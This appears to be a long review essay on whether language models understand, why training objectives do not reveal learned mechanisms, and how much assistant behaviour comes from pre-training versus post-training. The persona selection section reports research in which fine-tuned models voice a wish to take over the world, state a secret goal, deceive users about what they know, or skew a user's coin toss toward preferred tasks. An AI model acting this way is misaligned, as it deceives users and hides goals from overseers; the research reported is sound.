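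She argues more convincingly in a footnote that a high score on a test of "reasoning" does not show that a model reasons unless someone has a theory of how the system as built gets above chance. That requirement is fair, but it also applies to the claim that models only manipulate form, at least if the claim describes what happens inside them. If the claim means only that strings go in and strings come out, it is equally true of B at the telegraph.

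### The premise both sides share

Hinton and Sutskever reason that predicting the next word well requires a great deal, so a model that does it well must understand. Harper reasons that the task is to guess the next word, so guessing words is all the model does. All three infer what the trained model does from what its training rewards, but Harper reaches the opposite conclusion.

A very simple next-token predictor is a table that records, for every token, how often each token comes directly after it. Among predictors that can see only the latest token, this table has the lowest possible loss on the text it was made from. Its loss formula is the same as GPT-3's, but the table can't add, and nobody supposes that it understands anything. Since two systems with the same objective can differ this much, the objective does not settle what either of them does inside. *Against LLM Reductionism* argues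 that being trained on next-token prediction does not show how a model functions, and that nobody knows what abilities such training can or cannot produce.

### The reply that the inference confuses levels

Piper's main reply is that "just a next-token predictor" is false of ChatGPT or Claude, because assistants also go through post-training. To illustrate, she asked the base version of GPT-2 who was president in 1880, and it continued the sentence with invented political history. A commenter objected that models are next-token predictors at every stage, since later training only shifts the probabilities. Piper's example doesn't settle the matter, because GPT-2 differs from Claude in size as well as in training, and she calls it a very weak predictor.

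Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, takes up the commenters' objection and answers it without relying on later training. Even if prediction produced everything in the model, he argues, calling it "just" a predictor mixes up different levels of description. He draws the levels in parallel for people and machines:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
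| What designed the learner | Evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction | Companies, which want profit |
| What the learner trains on | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What it acquires | Knowledge of tigers, rules for arithmetic | Probably also a model of the world |
| What carries this out | Nerve cells | Arithmetic on the model's weights and activity |

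Alexander says next-token prediction may have built a model whose working doesn't consist of thoughts about what token comes next. He compares this to evolution, which shaped the human brain by favouring whatever helped people to have surviving children. Someone can use that brain to do a maths problem without thinking about sex, or about how good marks lead to a good job and so to a family, and a monk can use it to take a vow of celibacy.

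Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner give the mistake a name in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). They call it the redescription fallacy. Someone commits it by arguing that a system cannot have some mental capacity merely because a humbler description of its operations is available. Applied to language models, the argument is:

1. A language model's operations consist of next-token predictions.
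2. Therefore a language model does not understand language.

The fact that a language model predicts words doesn't by itself show that it can't understand language. That conclusion needs a further premise, that nothing whose operations consist of next-token predictions can understand language, and this premise is the point in dispute. Millière and Buckner give parallel cases. A piano consists of hammers that strike strings, but it would be silly to conclude that a piano can't produce harmony. Brain activity consists of nerve cells firing, but few people conclude that brains can't think. In each case the description of the parts is true, but what the whole can do depends on how they work together.

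Harper's sentence commits the fallacy as it stands. The octopus argument avoids it by offering a reason for the missing premise, namely that a learner of strings gets only one side of the relation that constitutes meaning. Rejecting the conclusion therefore requires faulting one of the argument's steps, and step 3 looks the weakest, because one side of a relation can carry much information about the other. Suppose someone has a table of the straight-line distances between fifty towns, with a number in place of each town's name. The table fixes the shape of the map, except that the map might be rotated or mirrored. If the person then learns where three of the towns are, and those three don't lie in a line, they can work out the positions of the other forty-seven. Text might similarly constrain what the world is like, and the text-only models that ranked colours by similarity had evidently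 recovered a little of its structure.

But the person with the table still needs those three towns. In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes a similar argument about words. He argues that a learner must first connect a minimal set of words to things by sensing and acting. Definitions can then supply the rest, because that set is large enough to define every other word in the dictionary. A text-only model has the definitions but lacks the starting set. This gap is real, but the octopus argument's conclusion that such a model can learn nothing of meaning overstates it.

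### How far the reply goes

Evolution shaped both sunflowers and people who do maths by the same criterion, surviving offspring, so that criterion is a poor guide to which of them can think. Alexander's analogy is therefore effective against Harper, but it doesn't support the opposite conclusion, that language models understand. Alexander also claims that, above the strange low-level details, both people and models do "good, normal thinking". That claim needs evidence about mechanisms, and the finding he cites, about how Claude works out where a line of text should break, shows an intricate calculation rather than anything recognisable as thought.

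The middle of his comparison is also open to dispute. Predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its sensations, is influential, but neuroscientists still argue over how much of the brain it describes. Alexander calls its likeness to next-token training close but not exact. After a bad prediction, an animal can move its head and look again or poke the object to see what happens, but a language model's outputs during pre-training don't change the text it gets next.

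Bender rejects treating the brain as a kind of computer. Her article lists earlier comparisons that seemed natural in their day. Descartes described the nervous system in terms of hydraulic machinery, Herbert Spencer compared the brain to a piano, and in the twentieth century the usual comparison was to telephone wiring. These examples are a good reason not to mistake the computer metaphor for a fact, but they don't show that it is wrong. Sam Altman of OpenAI joked in a post that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u", claiming that people work the same way as language models. Bender answers in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people do reuse one another's phrases, but "because they're meaningful to us" and because they want to communicate something. Altman does assume what he needs to prove. The evolution analogy still holds even if Bender is right about brains, because it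 requires only that a process can select for one thing and produce another.

Piper also argues from what the systems do. She asks how a model that could only produce the likeliest next token could write surprising text on request. Her question challenges the view that the model picks a common word each time, but prediction easily accounts for this case, because a surprising sentence is a likely continuation of a request for one. Her other example is harder to dismiss. While she worked on something else, Claude found a screenshot of an error message on her computer and fixed the fault in a game it was modifying for her, and the game then ran. The ELIZA effect cannot account for this, because imagining a mind behind the code does not make a game run. Whether such competence amounts to understanding is a separate question, and Piper allows that displaying an aspect of intelligence may differ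 from having it.

### Grounding in images and action

The deflationary view is strongest for a model that has only ever received text, because such a model cannot pick a coconut out of a row of fruit, however well it writes about coconuts. It is less clear how much this matters for meaning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in the 1970s that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, suggest that a model's words might refer for a similar reason, since they come from people who used them to refer. Unlike a text-only model, though, Putnam could have learned to recognise an elm by looking at some.

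Many current models train on images as well as text, and can point out the coconut in a photograph. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, and captioned pictures supply some of what is outside. They limited their claim to systems trained on form alone and allowed that richer training data might teach some aspects of meaning. Their argument therefore does not apply to these models, and anyone who claims that today's assistants only manipulate form needs a different one. Harnad's requirement is stricter. He wants the learner to find out for itself, by sensing and acting, which things belong in a category, and captions don't meet this requirement because the people who wrote them have already done the sorting.

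Language models come closest to having contact with what their words refer to when they write computer code. Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the published programs in the language Java, with no way to run them and no examples of their output, and argued that it could not be expected to work out what a program does. Coding agents now write a program, run it, read the error and try again, and developers also use the results of such runs in training. A line of code refers largely to what the computer does when it runs the line, and these systems have direct contact with that, though not with ropes, coconuts or bears.

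## The view that the ability is not understood

The developers of a coding agent wrote its training program, chose its data and set its objective, but nobody wrote the rules it uses to find and fix errors. Many researchers say the developers therefore don't know what the agent learned or how it uses what it learned. If these researchers are right, Hinton and Harper are both too confident.

The usual slogan is that AI systems are "grown, not built". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credits a version of it to his co-founder Chris Olah in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). In ordinary software, he writes, a video-game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. He compares training to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species, the light and the trellis but not the exact shape. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, made a similar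 comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), saying that someone can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, and still have to ask "how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

### What different people mean by it

People who agree with the slogan disagree about what is missing. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) mainly meant that tools were missing. He wrote that no technique could yet satisfactorily explain what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using to produce an output. He believed that most researchers who build these models shared this view, though he did not poll them. He thought any precise explanation would be too complex for a human to follow, because a model has hundreds of billions of connections. But he also listed evidence that models represent facts about colours, places and board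 games, so he did not mean that researchers knew nothing.

Amodei thinks people understand language models in principle but not in detail. He compares them to economies and snowflakes, whose general principles are understood even though people can't explain each one. He expects the gap to close, and said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. An MRI scan can find a tumour without explaining how the brain works, so an equivalent for AI could be reliable without fully explaining how the models work.

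Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, are much less hopeful. They write that "Engineers failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it". Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes this passage and, despite its title, largely accepts it. In *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the parts people do understand are at the wrong level. They compare this to a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Quantum physics covers everything the gears do, but a person who asks how a differential works wants to hear about gears. Similarly, knowing a transformer's arithmetic does not explain how it manages "talking to people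 like a person".

Simon and colleagues, who expect a scientific theory of deep learning, think the missing part is a general account of training. They write that understanding "remains primitive" and that developers still find their methods largely by trial and error.

Bowman, Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask what mechanism a finished model uses, while Simon and colleagues ask why training produces that mechanism.

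### Why a low loss does not identify the mechanism

The main argument for the view runs as follows:

1. The loss depends only on the probabilities that a model outputs.
2. Many different computations can output the same probabilities, or nearly the same.
3. A low loss therefore does not show which of these computations a model carries out.
4. That depends on the architecture, the data, the random starting weights and the update rule as well, and no current theory predicts from all these what a large language model will learn.
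5. So developers can know everything about how they trained a model and still not know how it works.

Testing a model on new text can show that it has only memorised its training text. But if two computations give the same output for every possible input, no such test can tell them apart, and researchers have to look inside the model.

The best-studied example is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a 59-hour clock, which allows 3,481 different addition problems. They reported that networks with perfect scores used different algorithms.

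Both algorithms are easier to follow on a twelve-hour clock. The network first represents each number as a point on a circle. In the Clock algorithm, which other researchers had described earlier, it then adds the two angles. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°, which add up to 390°. That is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. Adding the angles requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a transformer's attention step can perform it.

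The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead of multiplying the inputs. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°, as do the midpoints of 0 and 1 and of 11 and 2. The other pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints in the opposite direction, at 195°. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on a single line through the centre, and each sum has its own line. The network only needs to determine which line, or slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoints are all at the centre, where the lines cross.

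The two algorithms give each candidate answer c a different score:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

Here p is the number of hours on the clock, and k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, it is 0.97 for 0 + 1, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and zero for 1 + 7.

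Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention weights they held constant. The score for the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers only in the network with fixed attention. When they cut that network down to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, against 75 per cent for the Clock formula. With a single circle, the network got only 33 per cent of the sums right and failed completely at certain differences, as the Pizza formula predicts. It got 91 per cent right with three circles and all of them with six, because numbers opposite each other on one circle need not be opposite on another. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or three-dimensional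 curves, which the team left for later study.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They relate it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to split a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, 10 and 3 can be added on a twelve-hour clock by adding them on a three-hour clock and a four-hour clock. Both give 1, and 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4. The exact method does not work for 59, because a prime cannot be split this way. The team argues that networks do something similar but approximate. Each group of neurons picks out a set of answers that are close together on its own circle, and the right answer is the one the sets have in common. When the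 team replaced neurons with simple wave formulas of the kind their account predicts, most of the networks they tested stayed accurate.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded two of the networks that Zhong's team had trained, one of each supposed type, and examined the neurons just after the attention step. In both networks, the activity of neurons sharing a circle formed the flat disc expected from the Pizza algorithm. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible but does not arise naturally. Zhong's team had relied mostly on the output scores, which could differ between two networks even if they shared this step.

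Whichever team is right, knowing the objective was not enough to settle whether the networks used one algorithm or two. Researchers also had every weight of some very small networks, and a task with 3,481 possible questions, and still disagreed. Part of the dispute is about how abstract a description of an algorithm should be. McCracken's team compares Clock and Pizza to two programs that search in the same order but store their lists differently, and most programmers would say such programs use the same algorithm.

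*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes a later, more direct test of the argument. Networks were trained on modular addition with the same data, starting weights, loss and settings, but with different update rules. The usual rule gives some neurons larger corrections than others, and the changed rule gave every neuron a correction of the same size. The change moved the training loss by no more than a few per cent and lowered accuracy on new sums by about two percentage points. The networks still computed with circles, but the computation could be concentrated in a few neurons or spread over nearly all of them, depending on the rule. So networks with nearly the same loss and the same abstract algorithm can have different circuits.

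Language models can add in a similar way. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, uses circles for ordinary addition and reuses them to work out which month is six months after August.

### What learning theory can say

The argument's fourth step would fail if someone had a good enough theory of training. As Simon and colleagues see it, the obstacle is complexity, since nothing in the process is hidden. The weights affect one another in nonlinear ways, and nobody has found a simple description of the data. They give five lines of evidence that a theory is nevertheless taking shape:

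| Line of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear steps learn the strongest patterns in the data first |
| Limits, such as infinitely wide networks | The scaling of the output determines whether internal features change during training or stay almost fixed |
| Simple empirical laws | The loss falls as a power of model size, data and computing power |
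| Training settings that theorists can disentangle | With the right scaling, a step size tuned on a small model also suits a large one |
| Behaviour common to many systems | Image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random input |

Some of these results are precise. Suppose the loss is a simple bowl, L = ½sθ², where s, the sharpness, measures how steeply it curves. One step of gradient descent with step size η replaces θ with (1 − ηs)θ. If s is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots the bottom by more than the last one, and training diverges. With a step size of 0.01, that happens above a sharpness of 200. When researchers train real networks on all the data at every step, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists can now explain fairly well why it stops climbing, but not why it climbs in realistic networks.

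None of this yet shows what a language model has learned. Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or can reliably calculate the exponents in advance. They also say it is an open question whether training favours functions that are simple in some precise sense. This matters for the argument about the objective, because if training always found the simplest function with a low loss, the objective and that preference together might determine much more of what a model learns than the objective alone.

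Theorists have made the most progress on small cases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains quantitatively how the neurons of a two-layer network combine to add, and how training produces them. But some basic facts about this task remain unexplained. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer makes a simple network use far fewer circles, and they say they don't know why.

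Simon and colleagues hope their theory will be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology and the study of a model's abilities and personality as the psychology. They accept that the physics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. The theory might therefore do all they hope and still not explain how a model keeps track of who said what.

### Tests of understanding

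A demanding test of whether anyone understands a system is whether they could write its algorithm by hand. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, passes easily. Yudkowsky and Soares note that its engineers could say exactly what every number in it meant, because otherwise they would not have put it there. The Pizza algorithm also passes, since Zhong's team could write a version of it in three steps of trigonometry. Nobody can do anything similar for conversation. But people can fail this test and still know a good deal about a system, as neuroscientists do about brains, which they cannot build. The test also has to exclude copying a model's weights, since a programmer could reproduce the model exactly that way and learn nothing.

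Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that nobody will ever pass this test for the abilities that matter most. A complete set of readable rules for what a language model does would amount to an expert system, an older kind of program that follows hand-written rules. Expert systems have always been weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules exist. But this history shows only that the rules people managed to write were weaker. Nobody had described the Pizza algorithm before researchers found it in a network, but they were able to write it down after finding it.

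Another test of understanding is whether people can predict what a model will do in new cases. SEGyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work* that someone who asks a model for a poem cannot work out from the training code what the poem will be. Developers are better at predicting a model's loss, and OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's from small models that together used about 0.1 per cent of the resources. A model's skills are harder to predict, and Bowman compares investing in a larger model to "buying a mystery box". GPT-3 had been out for months before researchers discovered that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning.

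Successful prediction doesn't always require understanding, though. A person who uses an assistant every day learns what it tends to get wrong without necessarily knowing why. A prediction is better evidence of understanding when it follows from a proposed mechanism, as when the Pizza formula predicted which sums the cut-down network would get wrong.

A third test, which engineers might prefer, is whether someone can repair a fault on purpose. In 2024 many models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce looked at which parts of a small Llama model were most active when it made this mistake, and found several associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the activity for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky, who saw the demonstration,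 says he applauded because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thinking so directly. He adds that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

The repair is good evidence that those associations caused the error, provided that suppressing unrelated activity doesn't also correct it. The repair does not show how the model compares decimals when nothing interferes. People can repair things they don't understand, for example by restarting them, so the test is informative only if the repairer could explain beforehand why the repair should work.

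### No access, no theory or an incomplete theory

At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience who fully understands how modern AI systems work. He answered that nobody does and that the systems "are black boxes". Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, agrees that nobody fully understands them, but objects that calling them black boxes confuses being unable to look inside with not having finished working out what is there. Only people without the weights, such as those who use a model over the internet, are unable to look inside. Henry compares the systems to a worm that nobody calls a black box, although biologists, who mapped its 302 nerve cells in the 1980s, still argue about what the wiring does.

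An incomplete theory is also different from no theory. Botanists did not design the tomato plant either, and they can answer a good part of Wattenberg's question. Developers didn't understand a model when it was new because they grew it rather than designed it, but they may still be able to find out how it works.

People who say that models are well understood often confuse knowing how a model is built with knowing what it has learned. In a Hacker News discussion that Philpax started in 2025 about SEGyges's essay, one commenter wrote, "We built these things, we know exactly how they work". Elsewhere in the thread, the same commenter agreed that nobody understands the features a network learns, and said that this was equally true of a spam filter. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that this gap in understanding is unique to language models, or that it shows they are conscious. But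 a spam filter only sorts messages into two groups, so there is much less about it to explain.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, made a similar mistake with more at stake. It told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate later conceded that it was untrue. Keller and Eisenmann say that researchers have only partial explanations of processes simpler than a model's high-level abilities.

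## How much of conversation comes from prediction and how much from later training

Kelsey Piper objected to calling ChatGPT or Claude "just a next-token predictor" because these assistants have also had post-training. Her objection matters much less if base models can already converse. Researchers can test whether they can, because some developers release a base model alongside the assistant they made from it.

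### What a base model does with a question

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models given only a question tend to repeat it, add more questions, supply background, or answer it in a way that people don't find helpful. All of these are reasonable ways to continue an exam paper, a list of frequently asked questions or an article.

Even a fully trained assistant can continue a text instead of replying to it when the usual formatting is missing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally surround a user's message. The model wrote the end of a computer file that might have contained the sentence, rather than a poem.

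A base model does much better when the text looks like a transcript. If a developer puts the heading "Human" before the question and "Assistant" after it, the most likely continuation is whatever an assistant would say. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much polishing, and in each one the assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. When the model predicted the next "Human" heading, the program ended the reply and waited for the real human to type.

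The largest of these models had 52 billion weights, and all had been trained only by next-token prediction on web pages, books and some computer code. Contractors asked them for help with any text-based task and chose between replies from two models at a time. Over about 6,000 comparisons, the contractors' preference for larger models grew steadily up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off. The team suspects that the contractors were working too fast to notice the difference. The models did worse with one sample conversation in the prompt than with fourteen. The team did not test prompts without samples, because the models would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format.

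None of the fourteen conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. They were evidently writing as the kind of character shown in the prompt, rather than just copying its replies.

A prompt is different from further training on the same text. If the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63, a model will give a high probability to 64. If developers train the model on that list instead, it learns to expect such lists, and won't start one at 64. Askell and colleagues found a way to make the effect of a prompt permanent, which they call context distillation. They trained a copy of the model to make the same predictions without the prompt C as the original made with it:

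$$L(\theta) = D\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the copy and X is ordinary text. The contractors preferred the prompted original to the copy only about 53 per cent of the time. This suggests that post-training, at least in part, makes a model do by default what it could already do in the right context.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, have turned this idea into a general account of assistants. They say that they did not originate it, and trace it to several writers from 2022 onwards. It makes two claims:

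1. During pre-training, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
2. Post-training refines the model's version of one persona, the Assistant, and users of the finished system are mainly interacting with that persona.

The first claim rests on the argument that predicting text well requires modelling the people in it. The second treats each training example as evidence. If developers train a model to give reply y to message x, the persona selection model asks what sort of character would say y in response to x, and predicts that the Assistant will become more like that character. In symbols, the weight on a character c changes like this:

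$$P(c\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the Assistant is a saboteur rather than a competent programmer. A competent programmer leaves a certain security hole in one program out of 1,000, and a saboteur leaves it in one out of two. Each training example with the hole multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 500, so they are about 1 to 2 after one example and about 250 to 1 after two. But if the user had asked for insecure code, either character would have supplied it, and the odds would hardly move.

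In several experiments, training a model on one kind of text changed how it responded to other prompts. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests and later produced text expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world. When the researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code but kept the code the same, the model no longer produced such text. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. A third team trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", with no examples of German replies. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German.

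Of these, the experiment with the changed requests is the best evidence, because the code was the same and only what it implied about the writer had changed. If the model simply learned to reproduce strings, there would be no reason to expect the difference.

The evidence from everyday behaviour is weaker. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology", as if it were human. But articles on the subject are usually written that way, so the model could have been repeating a stock phrase rather than simulating a person. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and would deliver the goods in person, which is harder to explain as a stock phrase. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which mentioned a secret goal. The model continued by giving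 the goal as making paperclips, a standard example from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, though the researchers had supplied the idea that there was one.

Some model behaviour is unlike that of any human character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent Assistant and did it badly, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and other behaviour is explained as bad acting, very little could count against it. The theory is easier to test where it predicts how a particular change in training will alter the Assistant.

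### Whether the persona accounts for everything

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. One extreme is what they call the operating system view, in which the model only runs the simulation and all the goals belong to the characters in it. The other extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask.

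They also describe a possibility in between. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray an Assistant who lies, or it could switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, no character would be lying, but the system as a whole would still be deceiving the user, and studying the characters one at a time would not reveal the deception.

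One of their experiments shows that a post-trained model is no longer purely a predictor of human text. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will be asked to solve a simple probability problem (heads) or plan to poison a city's water supply (tails). The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. Over 50 versions of the test, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the model systematically favoured the result that led to the task it preferred as an assistant. The base model behind it typically gave each result about 50 per cent.

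The model was continuing the user's text, and an Assistant's preferences shouldn't affect how a user's coin lands. Supporters of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters, while supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the model has acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues do not think that this result, or the others they discuss, gives much evidence for choosing between these views.

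### How little training it takes

If post-training mostly selects a character, a small amount of it should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested this in *LIMA* (2023) by training a base model from Meta, with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples of a request and a good reply, without reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from internet forums and how-to articles, and the team wrote 200 themselves. The idea behind the experiment, which they named the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that later training teaches it which format to use with users.

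Crowd workers then compared replies to 300 new requests. They rated the new model's reply as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of cases. The figure was 65 per cent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The workers also tended to prefer the new model's replies to those from a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

None of the 1,000 training examples contained more than one exchange, and in six of ten live conversations the model stopped following instructions within three exchanges. The team added 30 longer dialogues and trained the base model again. The share of replies they judged excellent rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach a model a language or how to follow a discussion, so it must have had most of that ability already.

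While training on the 1,000 examples, the team also noticed that the model got worse at predicting other forum answers, as measured by its loss, while its own replies got better.

Lin and colleagues went further and used no later training. They first had the chat version of Llama 2 reply to 1,000 requests, then checked how the base model ranked each token in the replies. The chat model's token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent. The exceptions were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", which set the tone of a reply or introduce a refusal.

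This comparison makes the base model look better than it is, because at every step the model is given the assistant's reply so far and never has to recover from a bad start of its own. Also, the remaining 7.8 per cent is about 16 tokens in a 200-token reply, and one of them may decide whether the model answers or refuses.

Lin and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem, because the base model had to write the whole reply itself. They gave it a prompt with general instructions and three sample exchanges in the style of an assistant. OpenAI's models judged the replies. The base Mistral-7B scored 4.63 out of 5 with this prompt, and the official assistant version scored 4.44.

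### What later tests found

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried the same prompt on more models. They used MT-Bench, a test in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and a judge scores each reply out of 10.

| Model | Base model with prompt: first reply | Second reply | Assistant: first reply | Second reply |
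|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The prompted base models did fairly well on the first reply but much worse on the second, partly because the examples in the prompt all ended after one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each example, the second-reply score of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The assistant version scored 7.73, so the change closed just under half the gap.

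Judges can also prefer answers that are wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 examples that Zhou and colleagues had used and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On new maths problems, the maths-trained copy got 46.5 per cent right and the other 14.7 per cent. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the less accurate copy's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the maths-trained copy's 0.24 per cent, because a pleasant manner outweighed the errors. In further tests, about 100 examples were enough to correct most errors of format, while reasoning kept improving with thousands more. The earlier preference tests had therefore measured style and format, the part of post-training that takes the fewest examples.

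Some of this disagreement comes from the vagueness of "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a measurement. They ask for the length of the shortest program P that reaches a score of δ on a task T when it can use a model's weights θ:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

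The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Nobody can compute its shortest possible length, but any program that works sets an upper limit. For Olmo3-32B, an open model, a program of 4,358 bits was enough to reach 72.2 per cent on school maths problems. That is about 545 bytes, or roughly 90 words of text.

The team then compared versions of the smaller Olmo3-7B from different stages of training. With random weights, no program they tried got more than 1.1 per cent of the maths problems right. With the pre-trained weights, the best program got 67.6 per cent right but was about 625 kilobytes long. After post-training, making programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved the results. This suggests that the model gained the ability in pre-training, and that post-training greatly reduced the length of program needed to use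 it. But post-training had also included practice material for these same maths problems, which may explain part of the reduction.

### What changes inside the model

Researchers have also compared models' internal activity before and after post-training. If post-training mainly selects from what the base model already has, most features should survive it. According to Marks and colleagues, sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on the assistant made from it, which means that many of the same features are still in use. In 2025, Minder and colleagues compared two such models and found that fewer than 1 per cent of the features were specific to the post-trained one. The new features in this and similar work often involved refusing requests, responding to false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate the speakers.

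A few new features can still change a conversation a lot. A model that has learned to refuse will handle some requests quite differently, even if refusal accounts for a tiny part of its internal activity.

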